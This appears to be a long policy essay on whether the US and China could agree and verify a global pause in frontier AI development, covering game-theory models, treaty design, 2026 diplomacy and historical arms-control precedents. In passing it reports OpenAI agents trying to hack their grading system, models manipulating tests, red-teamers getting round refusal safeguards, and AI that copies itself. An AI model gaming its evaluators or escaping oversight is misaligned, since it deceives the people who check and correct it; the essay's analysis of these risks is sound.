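Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. In this game, called a *stag hunt*, each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma each side wants to cheat even if it expects the other to cooperate.

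Gan's prisoners' dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the risk from secret development exceeds 34%. He puts that risk at 20% when only one country advances. If it were 40%, the same as in an open race, a breakout would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.2. Cooperating is worth 2.5, so a country would have no reason to cheat a rival it trusted to cooperate.

Trust would still be a problem. In this version, waiting while a rival advances is worth only 0.4, so a country that expects a race should join it. A country should pause only if at least two-thirds sure its rival will pause too. Inspectors would have to provide that reassurance, even though they would no longer need to make cheating unprofitable.

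Researchers disagree about which game describes AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, were among the first to argue that AI is a problem of trust. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and they think this prospect also makes a race likely to cause war or loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a winner may never get such an advantage, because a losing rival can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

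Abraham and colleagues give an exact condition. Suppose that the first country to reach human-level general AI gets A, the other gets B, and hasty development by either costs both of them c. If x is the chance that a careful country still beats a hasty one, they are in a prisoners' dilemma when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 30% for x, a country gains 0.2 × 80, or 16, by speeding up. If the expected loss from speeding up is more than 16, neither country wants to do it first.

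Another LessWrong post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler test. If winning has value W and a catastrophe does harm D, building alone has negative expected value when the chance of catastrophe is above W / (W + D). The threshold is 10% for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, and 50% for someone who thinks the two are equally large. At the 10% threshold, several heads of frontier labs should already prefer a mutual pause, although governments would have to sign it.

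Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that pausing is in governments' own interest if they fear losing control of superintelligence enough. If they fear it less, they race, especially when they are nearly level and cutting corners could decide the winner. At intermediate levels of fear, the leader may pause while the follower tries to overtake. Some of these researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, but they concede that the conditions for one currently look limited. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could make cooperation possible.

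The two countries might have different incentives. One may fear AI enough to want a pause whenever its rival pauses, as in a stag hunt, while the other is still tempted to cheat. Inspectors would then have to reassure the first and deter the second. Designing a treaty for a stag hunt would be risky without good evidence that both governments fear AI that much.

### Could better algorithms end a pause?

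A cap on chips doesn't stop researchers from finding ways to do more with each chip. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed to train a model by two-thirds a year, as the 2025 draft assumes, the effect is like tripling the number of chips every year. Effective compute would double about every seven and a half months even with no new chips. That isn't much slower than the six-month doubling time in Gan's model, so his response window would continue to shrink.

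At that rate, in a little over four years, 16 H100s could train in a week a model that today takes 10^24 operations to train. The draft lets anyone keep that many H100s undeclared, and 10^24 operations is its highest limit.

For the same reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that countries could permanently stop AI development by threatening one another's data centres, since eventually nobody would need a large one to build AI more capable than today's best.

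If the draft's restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its current rate, those four years would become about 42. But a ban that drove away nine-tenths of researchers wouldn't necessarily slow progress that much, since a few talented people or capable AIs might make most of the important discoveries. Some improvements, such as software that helps an existing model use tools and check its answers, need little computing power and no new training.

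Governments could tighten the limits as methods improve. To keep the same ceiling on ability, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year and 10^23 after two. *AI breakout time* suggests that if somebody leaked a much more efficient training method, the authority in charge might even order the destruction of the most capable permitted model. This would restore the safety margin, but companies would lose products they already sell. Every such decision would give a government that was tired of the agreement another reason to leave.

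### How should an agreement end?

Governments may be more willing to accept tight limits if they know how those limits will be lifted. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specifies exactly when its purpose would be achieved and the agreement would end. Their terms for ending mostly cover countries that want to leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, for example, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. No country has left the Vienna Convention, which protects the ozone layer.

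Above all, Finke wants the conditions for loosening an AI agreement to reflect the real danger. They should also leave governments enough freedom, be easy to check and, if possible, have worked before. No single condition meets all four criteria well.

| Condition for loosening the limits | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute when it arrives | AI may still be dangerous, and developers can prepare to race on that day |
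| Approval by a council of experts | The council can consider many kinds of risk | Governments may not accept its judgement |
| No serious AI incidents | Organisations already record incidents | Someone could cause one to prolong the pause, and safety under the limits doesn't prove safety without them |
| A single international AI project | It could balance speed and safety without competitors | It would be hard to create and might become very powerful |

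Technical tests could give a council firmer evidence, but they are hard to design. Finke describes how paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get round safeguards meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. None of them succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public. A council that had relied on the first result would have loosened the treaty's limits too soon.

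Finke proposes imposing the limits now and deciding later what would justify lifting them. The Vienna Convention similarly committed countries to study the ozone problem, and binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke wants limits from the start because AI moves faster than damage to the ozone layer. A new organisation would then have five years to propose conditions for lifting them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

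In Gan's example, cooperation fails long before five years have passed. Finke's plan would therefore need a cap on chips, much cheaper monitoring or governments with more to gain from cooperating. A shorter pause would be easier to keep but would leave less time to agree on what counts as safe.

Finke would let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. The 2025 draft requires 12 months. A long notice period gives the remaining members more time to respond to a withdrawal, but it could keep every member bound if a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up. Finke chose the shorter period with that danger in mind, and would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

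If the members can't agree on the organisation's conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. Since an extension needs their consent, a country that wants to resume development only has to refuse. Renewing the limits automatically would prevent that, but governments unsure how dangerous AI will be in five years would then have more reason not to sign.

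## Would the American and Chinese governments agree?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but neither had agreed to slow AI development. That autumn the American president rejected a slowdown at least as openly as Beijing did, although frontier builders usually name China as the obstacle to a pause.

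### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies that day to use the term. The accord therefore covers today's frontier models as well as systems that might outperform all humans.

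Each company should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems unintentionally.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
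- A committee of independent directors who receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. None of these commitments limits how fast they may improve their models. An auditor could report that a company's controls had failed, but the accord gives no one the legal power to stop the next training run.

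Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he also planned to appoint about ten people to oversee the effort. The accord allows for its four steps to be made law one day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

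This is still a move towards oversight compared with early 2025, when Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls a full circle. The accord followed a summer in which AI models broke into other people's systems. So the administration does respond to incidents, but each time it has asked companies to act voluntarily.

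The United States can't promise China that American labs will pause unless it can make them pause, which probably requires a law. A formal treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president could avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president could drop it just as easily.

### What does Washington think of slowing down?

The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* treats regulation mainly as a threat to American leadership in AI, and argues that companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape" for the United States to keep its lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

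Trump's position had changed little a year later. When Xi Jinping visited Washington, Trump wanted nothing about AI development to change, according to n-tv's *China und USA richten Hotline für KI-Vorfälle ein* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on these talks, gives a different reason for staying ahead. He says Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that the American lead is the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against both countries stopping, because attackers and defenders would then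 both be limited to the models they already had.

Trump's view of AI is the bigger problem for a pause. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). A president who doesn't believe in the danger would see little to gain from even a perfectly verified pause, because he would expect America to lose its lead without becoming any safer. Better verification would mainly help persuade someone who already fears AI but distrusts China.

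### How did China answer the calls to slow down?

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, with a statement that, taken alone, sounds like a refusal. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

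Guo was more conciliatory the next day. He said AI was developing at an incredible speed and governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports him saying that no country or company could find effective solutions on its own. He wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules, and he pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released on the 14th. The framework updates their classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative countermeasures. Guo did not offer to limit Chinese development, but he did not rule out negotiating limits.

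Beijing seems to object to a slowdown mostly because Americans are asking for it. According to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, the research company Omdia thinks Chinese officials see the calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage. The experts whom the Global Times interviewed that month took the same view.

A few days before the essay, Chinese assistant foreign minister Liu Bin warned against letting individual countries and a handful of companies monopolise AI. He was opening a Beijing workshop for representatives of 37 countries, described in Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). China has also founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to help poorer countries access AI. A treaty that kept American models in the lead would look to Beijing much like the monopoly Liu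 described. A treaty that capped everyone and shared the benefits would fit China's stated position better, though negotiating it at the UN would be slow.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and several colleagues met Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in Beijing. Together they signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The Chinese signatories can't commit their government to anything, but their support shows that fear of losing control of AI isn't limited to the West.

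### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Xi told Trump at the White House in September that the two biggest AI powers were responsible for keeping the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). By the end of the three-day visit, the two governments had agreed to set up an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

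In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that he expected the American and Chinese governments to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, but that their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue does not commit either government to slowing development.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the two governments haven't said who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert. If a Chinese lab lost control of a swarm of AI agents, reporting it quickly would help American companies defend themselves, but it would also reveal to Washington what the lab had built and how badly the lab had guarded it. Unless the governments agree in advance on what they must report, each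 will be tempted to delay reporting until the other finds out anyway.

Hotlines have come before treaties. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. The crisis made both easier to accept, but the hotline didn't produce the ban, which the two governments had been negotiating for years.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence, with great interest but without defining it. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has said how the military agreement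 will work.

The military agreement builds on one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments could accept it easily, because generals usually want to stay in command and neither country has to let anyone inspect its weapons. A pause would require each of them to give up something valuable and open its data centres to a rival. Success with the easier promise is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a pause, though it does keep officials talking.

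Xi wants Washington to loosen its restrictions on advanced chips (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026, *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi*), but the Commerce Department moved to tighten them three days before he met Trump in Shenzhen. In principle, the United States could offer chips in return for inspections and a limit on training. But more chips would let China restart training faster if the agreement broke down, and Amodei wants Washington to seek cooperation without making any concessions on exports. That leaves American negotiators with little to offer except limits on American training.

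Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Can Britain broker a deal?

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wants members to agree on common principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he is presenting Britain as an honest broker. His government will seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

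On 30 November Burnham outlined a proposed Manchester Compact. It would call for people to be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, for developers to report incidents, and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The American companies had already promised similar measures in the White House accord. That should make the compact easier for Washington to sign, but it also means signing would change little in the United States.

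Britain has some advantages as a host. Its AI safety institute has tested frontier models from several companies, and the G20 already includes both the United States and China. But Britain is less obviously neutral, since in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs American and Chinese support. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a report in Politico, describes a "coalition of the willing" that faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. A coalition missing either country could still set useful testing standards, but it couldn't pause frontier AI development, because nearly all frontier labs are American or Chinese.

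Burnham admits it won't be easy to design a system of control that both countries accept. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026) dates the Manchester G20 summit to 27–28 November 2027. Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents covered only the next 6–12 months, so on his timetable the leaders would meet after the danger had arrived. G20 decisions also require consensus, and the group's declarations are not binding. The presidency is more useful for its year of preparatory meetings than for getting a treaty signed.

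### Could a pact work without trust?

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democrats, recommended before Xi's visit that the two countries use their talks to explore pacing frontier AI development. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that they establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. That would be a modest start, and neither government would have to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

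In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal that the two countries negotiate only about AI that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon, because neither gains from it. Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to run Israel's agency against money laundering, thinks that the two countries are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or the values AI should serve, and may not need to.

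Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than set a permanent speed limit. If those signs showed a dangerous ability developing faster than the safeguards against it, labs would have to slow or pause particular kinds of work. The signs might include AI doing much more AI research by itself, models becoming better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden jump in a developer's use of chips. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible, but says a selfish government would prefer to comply if cheating were likely enough to be discovered and the consequences serious enough. Gan's model of deterrence works the same way.

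Her plan has a political advantage because a president could sign it whether they think AI is dangerous or safe. One who thinks it is safe could sign expecting that the brakes would never be needed.

The governments would have trouble specifying which warning signs require labs to slow down. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that was grading them. If developments like these count, labs should already be slowing down, which Trump would not accept. Otherwise, the governments have to explain what would count, and an American lab will push for a threshold just above whatever it has built.

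The leader would also usually reach each threshold first. If only the lab that reaches it has to stop, American labs would repeatedly stop while Chinese ones caught up. If every lab has to stop, China would have to stop its labs because an American one had reached a threshold, and would want proof that it had. So even if the plan doesn't require the two governments to trust each other, it still requires inspectors whom both believe.

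Efforts against money laundering give some idea of how countries can enforce rules without trusting one another. Wagman chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review one another's laws and publicly list countries that fail. Banks then become wary of those countries, which is a heavy penalty for a small economy. But a similar list wouldn't deter the United States or China much. The only country able to punish either of them severely is the other, probably by restarting its own AI development.

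### What do American voters want?

In autumn 2026, 64% of American adults told AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, that AI is developing too fast. An American politician could therefore favour slowing it down without taking an eccentric position.

The answer doesn't show that 64% want a pause, let alone a treaty with China. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schools, or a data centre going up nearby. Rugaber and colleagues report that data centres have provoked grassroots opposition from supporters of both parties. This opposition has little to do with extinction. The answer also doesn't show how strongly people feel, or whether they would still want to slow down if Chinese companies carried on.

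Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 64% would still favour slowing down if America lost some of its lead, and that a quarter of those would change their vote over it. Then 8% of adults would vote on the issue. That could decide close elections, but it is a much weaker mandate than 64% would be. Pollsters could find the real figures by including the downsides in the question.

So far Trump has responded to public fears of AI with self-policing. The White House meeting that produced the accord was meant to address those fears. If voters accept self-policing as enough, the 64% will do little to bring about a pause. Another serious incident would test whether they accept it.

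### Why did earlier agreements hold or fail?

Advocates and sceptics both support their arguments with historical examples. The agreements below differ in how much a party could gain by cheating and how easily others could detect it, and these differences explain most of their outcomes.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the closest precedent for a treaty on superintelligence, because only one country had the technology and everyone could see that others would get it. Under the American proposal, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, from the mines onwards, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned before the controls began. Each side's proposal would have left the other vulnerable for a while. The UN's Atomic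 Energy Commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

The same quarrel about who goes first would probably come up over AI. A pause today would leave American labs in the lead, and they would still know how they got there. Beijing might reasonably ask to catch up before stopping, and Washington would refuse. A treaty in small steps, with both sides giving something up at each step, might avoid this, though neither the United States nor the Soviet Union offered one in 1946.

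The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the treaty had no inspectors. Soon afterwards the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little inside information about the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

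This is bad news for anyone relying on whistleblowers. Suppose that 10,000 people understood what the programme was for, and that it had an even chance of lasting 15 years without one of them exposing it. If p is each person's chance of doing so in a year, then:

(1 − p)^(10,000 × 15) = 0.5

This gives a p of about one in 200,000, compared with the one in a hundred used for a secret AI project in the section on verification. Soviet scientists could rarely travel, and many probably believed the cover story, so an AI project might leak much faster. But a closed state can keep a very large secret for a long time. The convention also failed when its members were least able to check compliance, and negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

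Strategic arms treaties did better because governments limited what they could already see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers, which satellites could count. Inspectors did not visit missile bases until the late 1980s. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down. The treaty survived because one radar wasn't enough for the Soviet Union to win a nuclear war, so the Americans could spend six years arguing about it.

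An AI treaty would have less room for error than a nuclear arms treaty. Hiding a hundred extra warheads changes little when each side already has more than a thousand, but hiding 10,000 chips might change a great deal if they were enough to train a model that could improve itself.

The 1972 limits had another weakness that limits on AI would share. They capped launchers but not warheads, so both countries added thousands of warheads by fitting several to each missile. A cap on chips that didn't cover training methods would similarly encourage developers to get more capability from each chip by improving those methods. The last treaty limiting strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Strategic arms control lasted about half a century, but it always depended on the two governments choosing to renew it.

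The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the four. Every country has joined, and they have eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But the conditions for it were unusually good. American officials calculated that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if nobody else did, because the cuts would prevent so many skin cancers. Chemical companies such as DuPont could sell substitutes. Members refused to trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid poor ones to switch.

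Cheating was also easy to notice. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The gas spreads through the air, where anyone can measure it, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace.

An AI pause could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and payments, but it would lack a substitute for the technology being stopped, unless researchers such as Bengio succeed in building a safer kind of AI that is as useful as the kind they want to stop. It would also lack the main thing that made Montreal easy, because a country that stopped alone would still face the danger from everyone else's models. AI is closer to biological weapons than to ozone-depleting chemicals in what a cheat could gain and how hard the cheat would be to catch, though the largest data centres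 are closer to missile silos in size and visibility.

### Do low odds make themselves true?

Pause advocates argue that builders who call a treaty impossible help to make it so. Katja Grace made a version of this complaint in her 2022 essay. On this view, officials don't pursue a treaty because the best-informed people in the field tell them there is no point in trying.

The games in the last section show when pessimism about a pause would be self-fulfilling. In the stag hunt version of Gan's model, both governments prefer a mutual pause, but each should join only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. If each puts the chance at 70%, both pause. If pessimists then persuade them that the chance is 60%, both race, which seems to confirm the pessimists' view. In the prisoners' dilemma version, each government is tempted to race whatever it expects the other to do, so optimism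 changes nothing without inspections.

Predicting that a pause is unlikely can therefore be self-fulfilling only if the governments want a pause but doubt each other. The American government in late 2026 doesn't fit that description. Trump's stated objections are that AI isn't a threat and that America should stay ahead, and a more hopeful forecast from Amodei wouldn't address either one. Xi's preferences are harder to judge.

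Forecasts that a treaty won't happen can also do harm more slowly. Some methods of verifying a treaty take years to develop, and governments won't fund them if they expect never to use them. If a frightened president then wants a treaty quickly, the tools won't be ready, which gives sceptics another reason for doubt. Baker and colleagues counted only a few million dollars in grants for one of the main hardware proposals, which suggests that this underfunding is already happening.

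Advocates also accuse the builders of lobbying for a race, and there is evidence for that. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for relief from state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in backing, campaigns against strict regulation, which it warns would help China. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of the fund's main backers and also signed the White House accord for the company. Anthropic's *2028* paper presents Chinese leadership in AI as a disaster and calls for tighter export controls.

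It is harder to show that this lobbying changed policy. Trump revoked Biden's order two months before OpenAI wrote its letter. Anthropic also has little influence over his administration: Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement, and Washington still licenses sales of a fairly advanced chip, the H200, to China, though Anthropic wants those sales stopped. Officials seem to adopt only the builders' arguments that suit them. Bessent repeats the argument that America must keep its lead, but some of the same companies have also asked for a slowdown, with no visible effect on policy.

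The builders answer that they have asked for coordination, and several have. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism. In July, more than 1,100 lab employees asked for the tools to pace AI, and Amodei's September essay called for global coordination, including with China. Anthropic also gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a group that supports political candidates who favour AI safeguards.

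They can't claim the dialogue with China as a result. Two days before Amodei published his essay, the Center for American Progress was already making recommendations for September talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had held them, before Xi arrived. The essay may have made AI more prominent at the summit, but officials had already planned to discuss it.

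China's first response suggests that how builders ask for restraint also matters. If they demand tighter chip controls at the same time, Beijing can easily dismiss the request as a trick. Amodei would say that America can slow down safely only with those controls. He may be right, but asking for both may also make China less likely to agree.

An AI builder could raise the odds of an agreement without pausing. Baker and colleagues put a year of grants for research on that hardware at $4.1 million, about a fifth of what Anthropic gave to Public First Action. A lab could double the research by matching that amount, and then offer its own data centres for testing the hardware.

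## Is feasibility what really divides the two sides?

If frontier AI builders would support a pause that the United States and China were certain to agree to, verify and maintain, then doubts about feasibility explain why they don't support stopping now. If they would still oppose it, something else divides them from pause advocates. In the earlier model, this test sets q to 100%, so the harm from a failed attempt no longer matters and a pause is worth having whenever r_P + d is lower than r_B.

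Support for a pause may depend on how long it lasts. Someone might gladly stop for two years to do safety research but refuse to stop for 30, even if they were certain everyone would comply.

### Who says they would support a pause that worked?

Anthropic came close to passing the test in June 2026. In its report calling for a pause mechanism, the company wrote that a worldwide slowdown in frontier development would "likely be a good thing", according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that, for Anthropic, a real pause would require major AI companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check.

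Amodei repeated those conditions to Good Morning America (2026) a few days later and said that "we should be willing to at least try". He added that he didn't trust China to act responsibly in a pause. These are all doubts about whether a pause would work, and neither he nor the company said that a pause meeting the conditions would still be a mistake. His December post took the same position, and *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that he also supports Andy Burnham's attempt to negotiate global rules through the G20.

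Holden Karnofsky, who helped persuade labs to adopt policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has said that if everyone thought as he does, the world would probably pause. In *We're Not Ready*, a 2023 post about whether he favoured a pause, he wrote that he normally assumes technological progress is good but makes an exception for AI because it could change the world so quickly. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

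Promises like these require no sacrifice unless a pause becomes likely, so they are weaker evidence than spending money or giving something up. The 2023 debate among people who thought AI was dangerous also suggests that feasibility is only part of the disagreement. Astral Codex Ten reports that the participants disagreed both about whether a pause was possible and about whether it would make things better or worse.

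### What did the commenters on Hubinger's proposal disagree about?

In 2026 Hubinger, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writing in a personal capacity, proposed a different way to slow down. Labs would have to give a fixed share of their compute to outside safety organisations or use it for safety research published in full. He preferred this to other slowdown proposals because it was concrete, verifiable and enforceable. Many employees know what their company's chips are doing, so someone could report cheating.

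Three of the people who replied argued at length about a global stop instead:

- The first, a self-described layman on treaties, wanted Anthropic to ask governments for one, and asked whether anybody had seriously made the case that it was infeasible.
- The second would impose a global pause if made dictator of the world, but thought one was probably infeasible for now.
- The third, who works for no AI developer, also wanted a pause but thought Hubinger's proposal was much easier to achieve.

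The second commenter divided everyone involved into three groups by the game they think they are playing. Some see a stag hunt, where they lack only trust, and some see a prisoners' dilemma, where they are tempted to cheat. The rest see a deadlock, where they would rather everyone carried on than everyone stopped.

Under Gan's scoring, a deadlock can arise if a government thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% whether or not anyone pauses, and that development brings a benefit of 0.5 instead of a cost of 0.8. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.5, or 3.2, while a mutual pause is still worth 2.5, so better inspections would not change this government's preference for racing.

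People in a deadlock fail the test. The second commenter guessed that lab employees were split among all three groups, that the companies were in a prisoners' dilemma or a deadlock, and that the American government was in a deadlock. China's position was unknown. If these guesses are right, feasibility explains why some builders oppose a pause, but not why others do or why Washington does.

The same commenter thought their main disagreement with the first commenter was probably about how much voters care, which is one part of feasibility. They said hostility to AI was "a mile wide and an inch deep", and that voters would punish politicians who damaged the economy or risked a war to stop AI. The first commenter replied that concern was growing among senior people in government and in AI, and that the economic damage might be small if people could keep using existing models.

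So feasibility can be the main disagreement between two people. But these two both wanted a pause, so they had little else to disagree about, and neither spoke for a lab. The third commenter thought the main disagreement with the rest of the world was about how likely AI is to be misaligned. Most people who accept that risk put it at perhaps 10% or less, and many would take a 10% chance of disaster in return for immortality and an end to their other problems, so they would turn down even a pause that was certain to hold.

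### How can Amodei call a pause undesirable and also support one?

In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: the threat from authoritarian states, AI's benefits, and his belief that people can build it safely. A pause that was certain to include China and to hold would remove only the first. Yet a week later he supported a global, verifiable pause.

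Amodei may have had two different pauses in mind. His worry about authoritarian states makes sense only if they continue developing AI while democracies stop. In September he also wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. His December statement is very close to his June one, so he seems to have found a pause that included China acceptable all along. On this reading, "undesirable" describes the kind of pause he thinks he could get.

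His other two reasons don't rule out a global pause either. A pause delays AI's benefits without destroying them. He can believe that people are able to build AI safely and still think they need more time, which is why he wants to slow down.

A less generous reading is that he can easily support a pause because he thinks the chance of getting one is "very low". Nothing he has said rules this out. But the first reading explains his statements in June, November and December together, although the sentence in the November essay makes no exception for a global pause.

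Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic ever comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, whatever China does and whether or not there is a treaty. By his own account, then, Anthropic continues partly because he is optimistic about alignment. Someone who didn't share that optimism would have a reason to stop even if a coordinated pause were impossible.

### Why do Belrose and Barnett oppose even a pause that works?

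Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group known for its open models, wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* for the 2023 debate. In a note, she gave two separate objections to a global pause. She thought one was unlikely to happen. She would also oppose one regardless, because the international authority needed to enforce it might become a permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

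Belrose also argued that a pause would make safety research worse. Researchers learn by trying ideas on real models, and a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4 or something weaker. She pointed to the years before 2020, when they had no general-purpose model to study and, in her view, achieved very little. This objection is weaker now, because researchers could spend a pause studying far more capable models. It would grow stronger again in a long pause, once they had learned most of what they could from those models.

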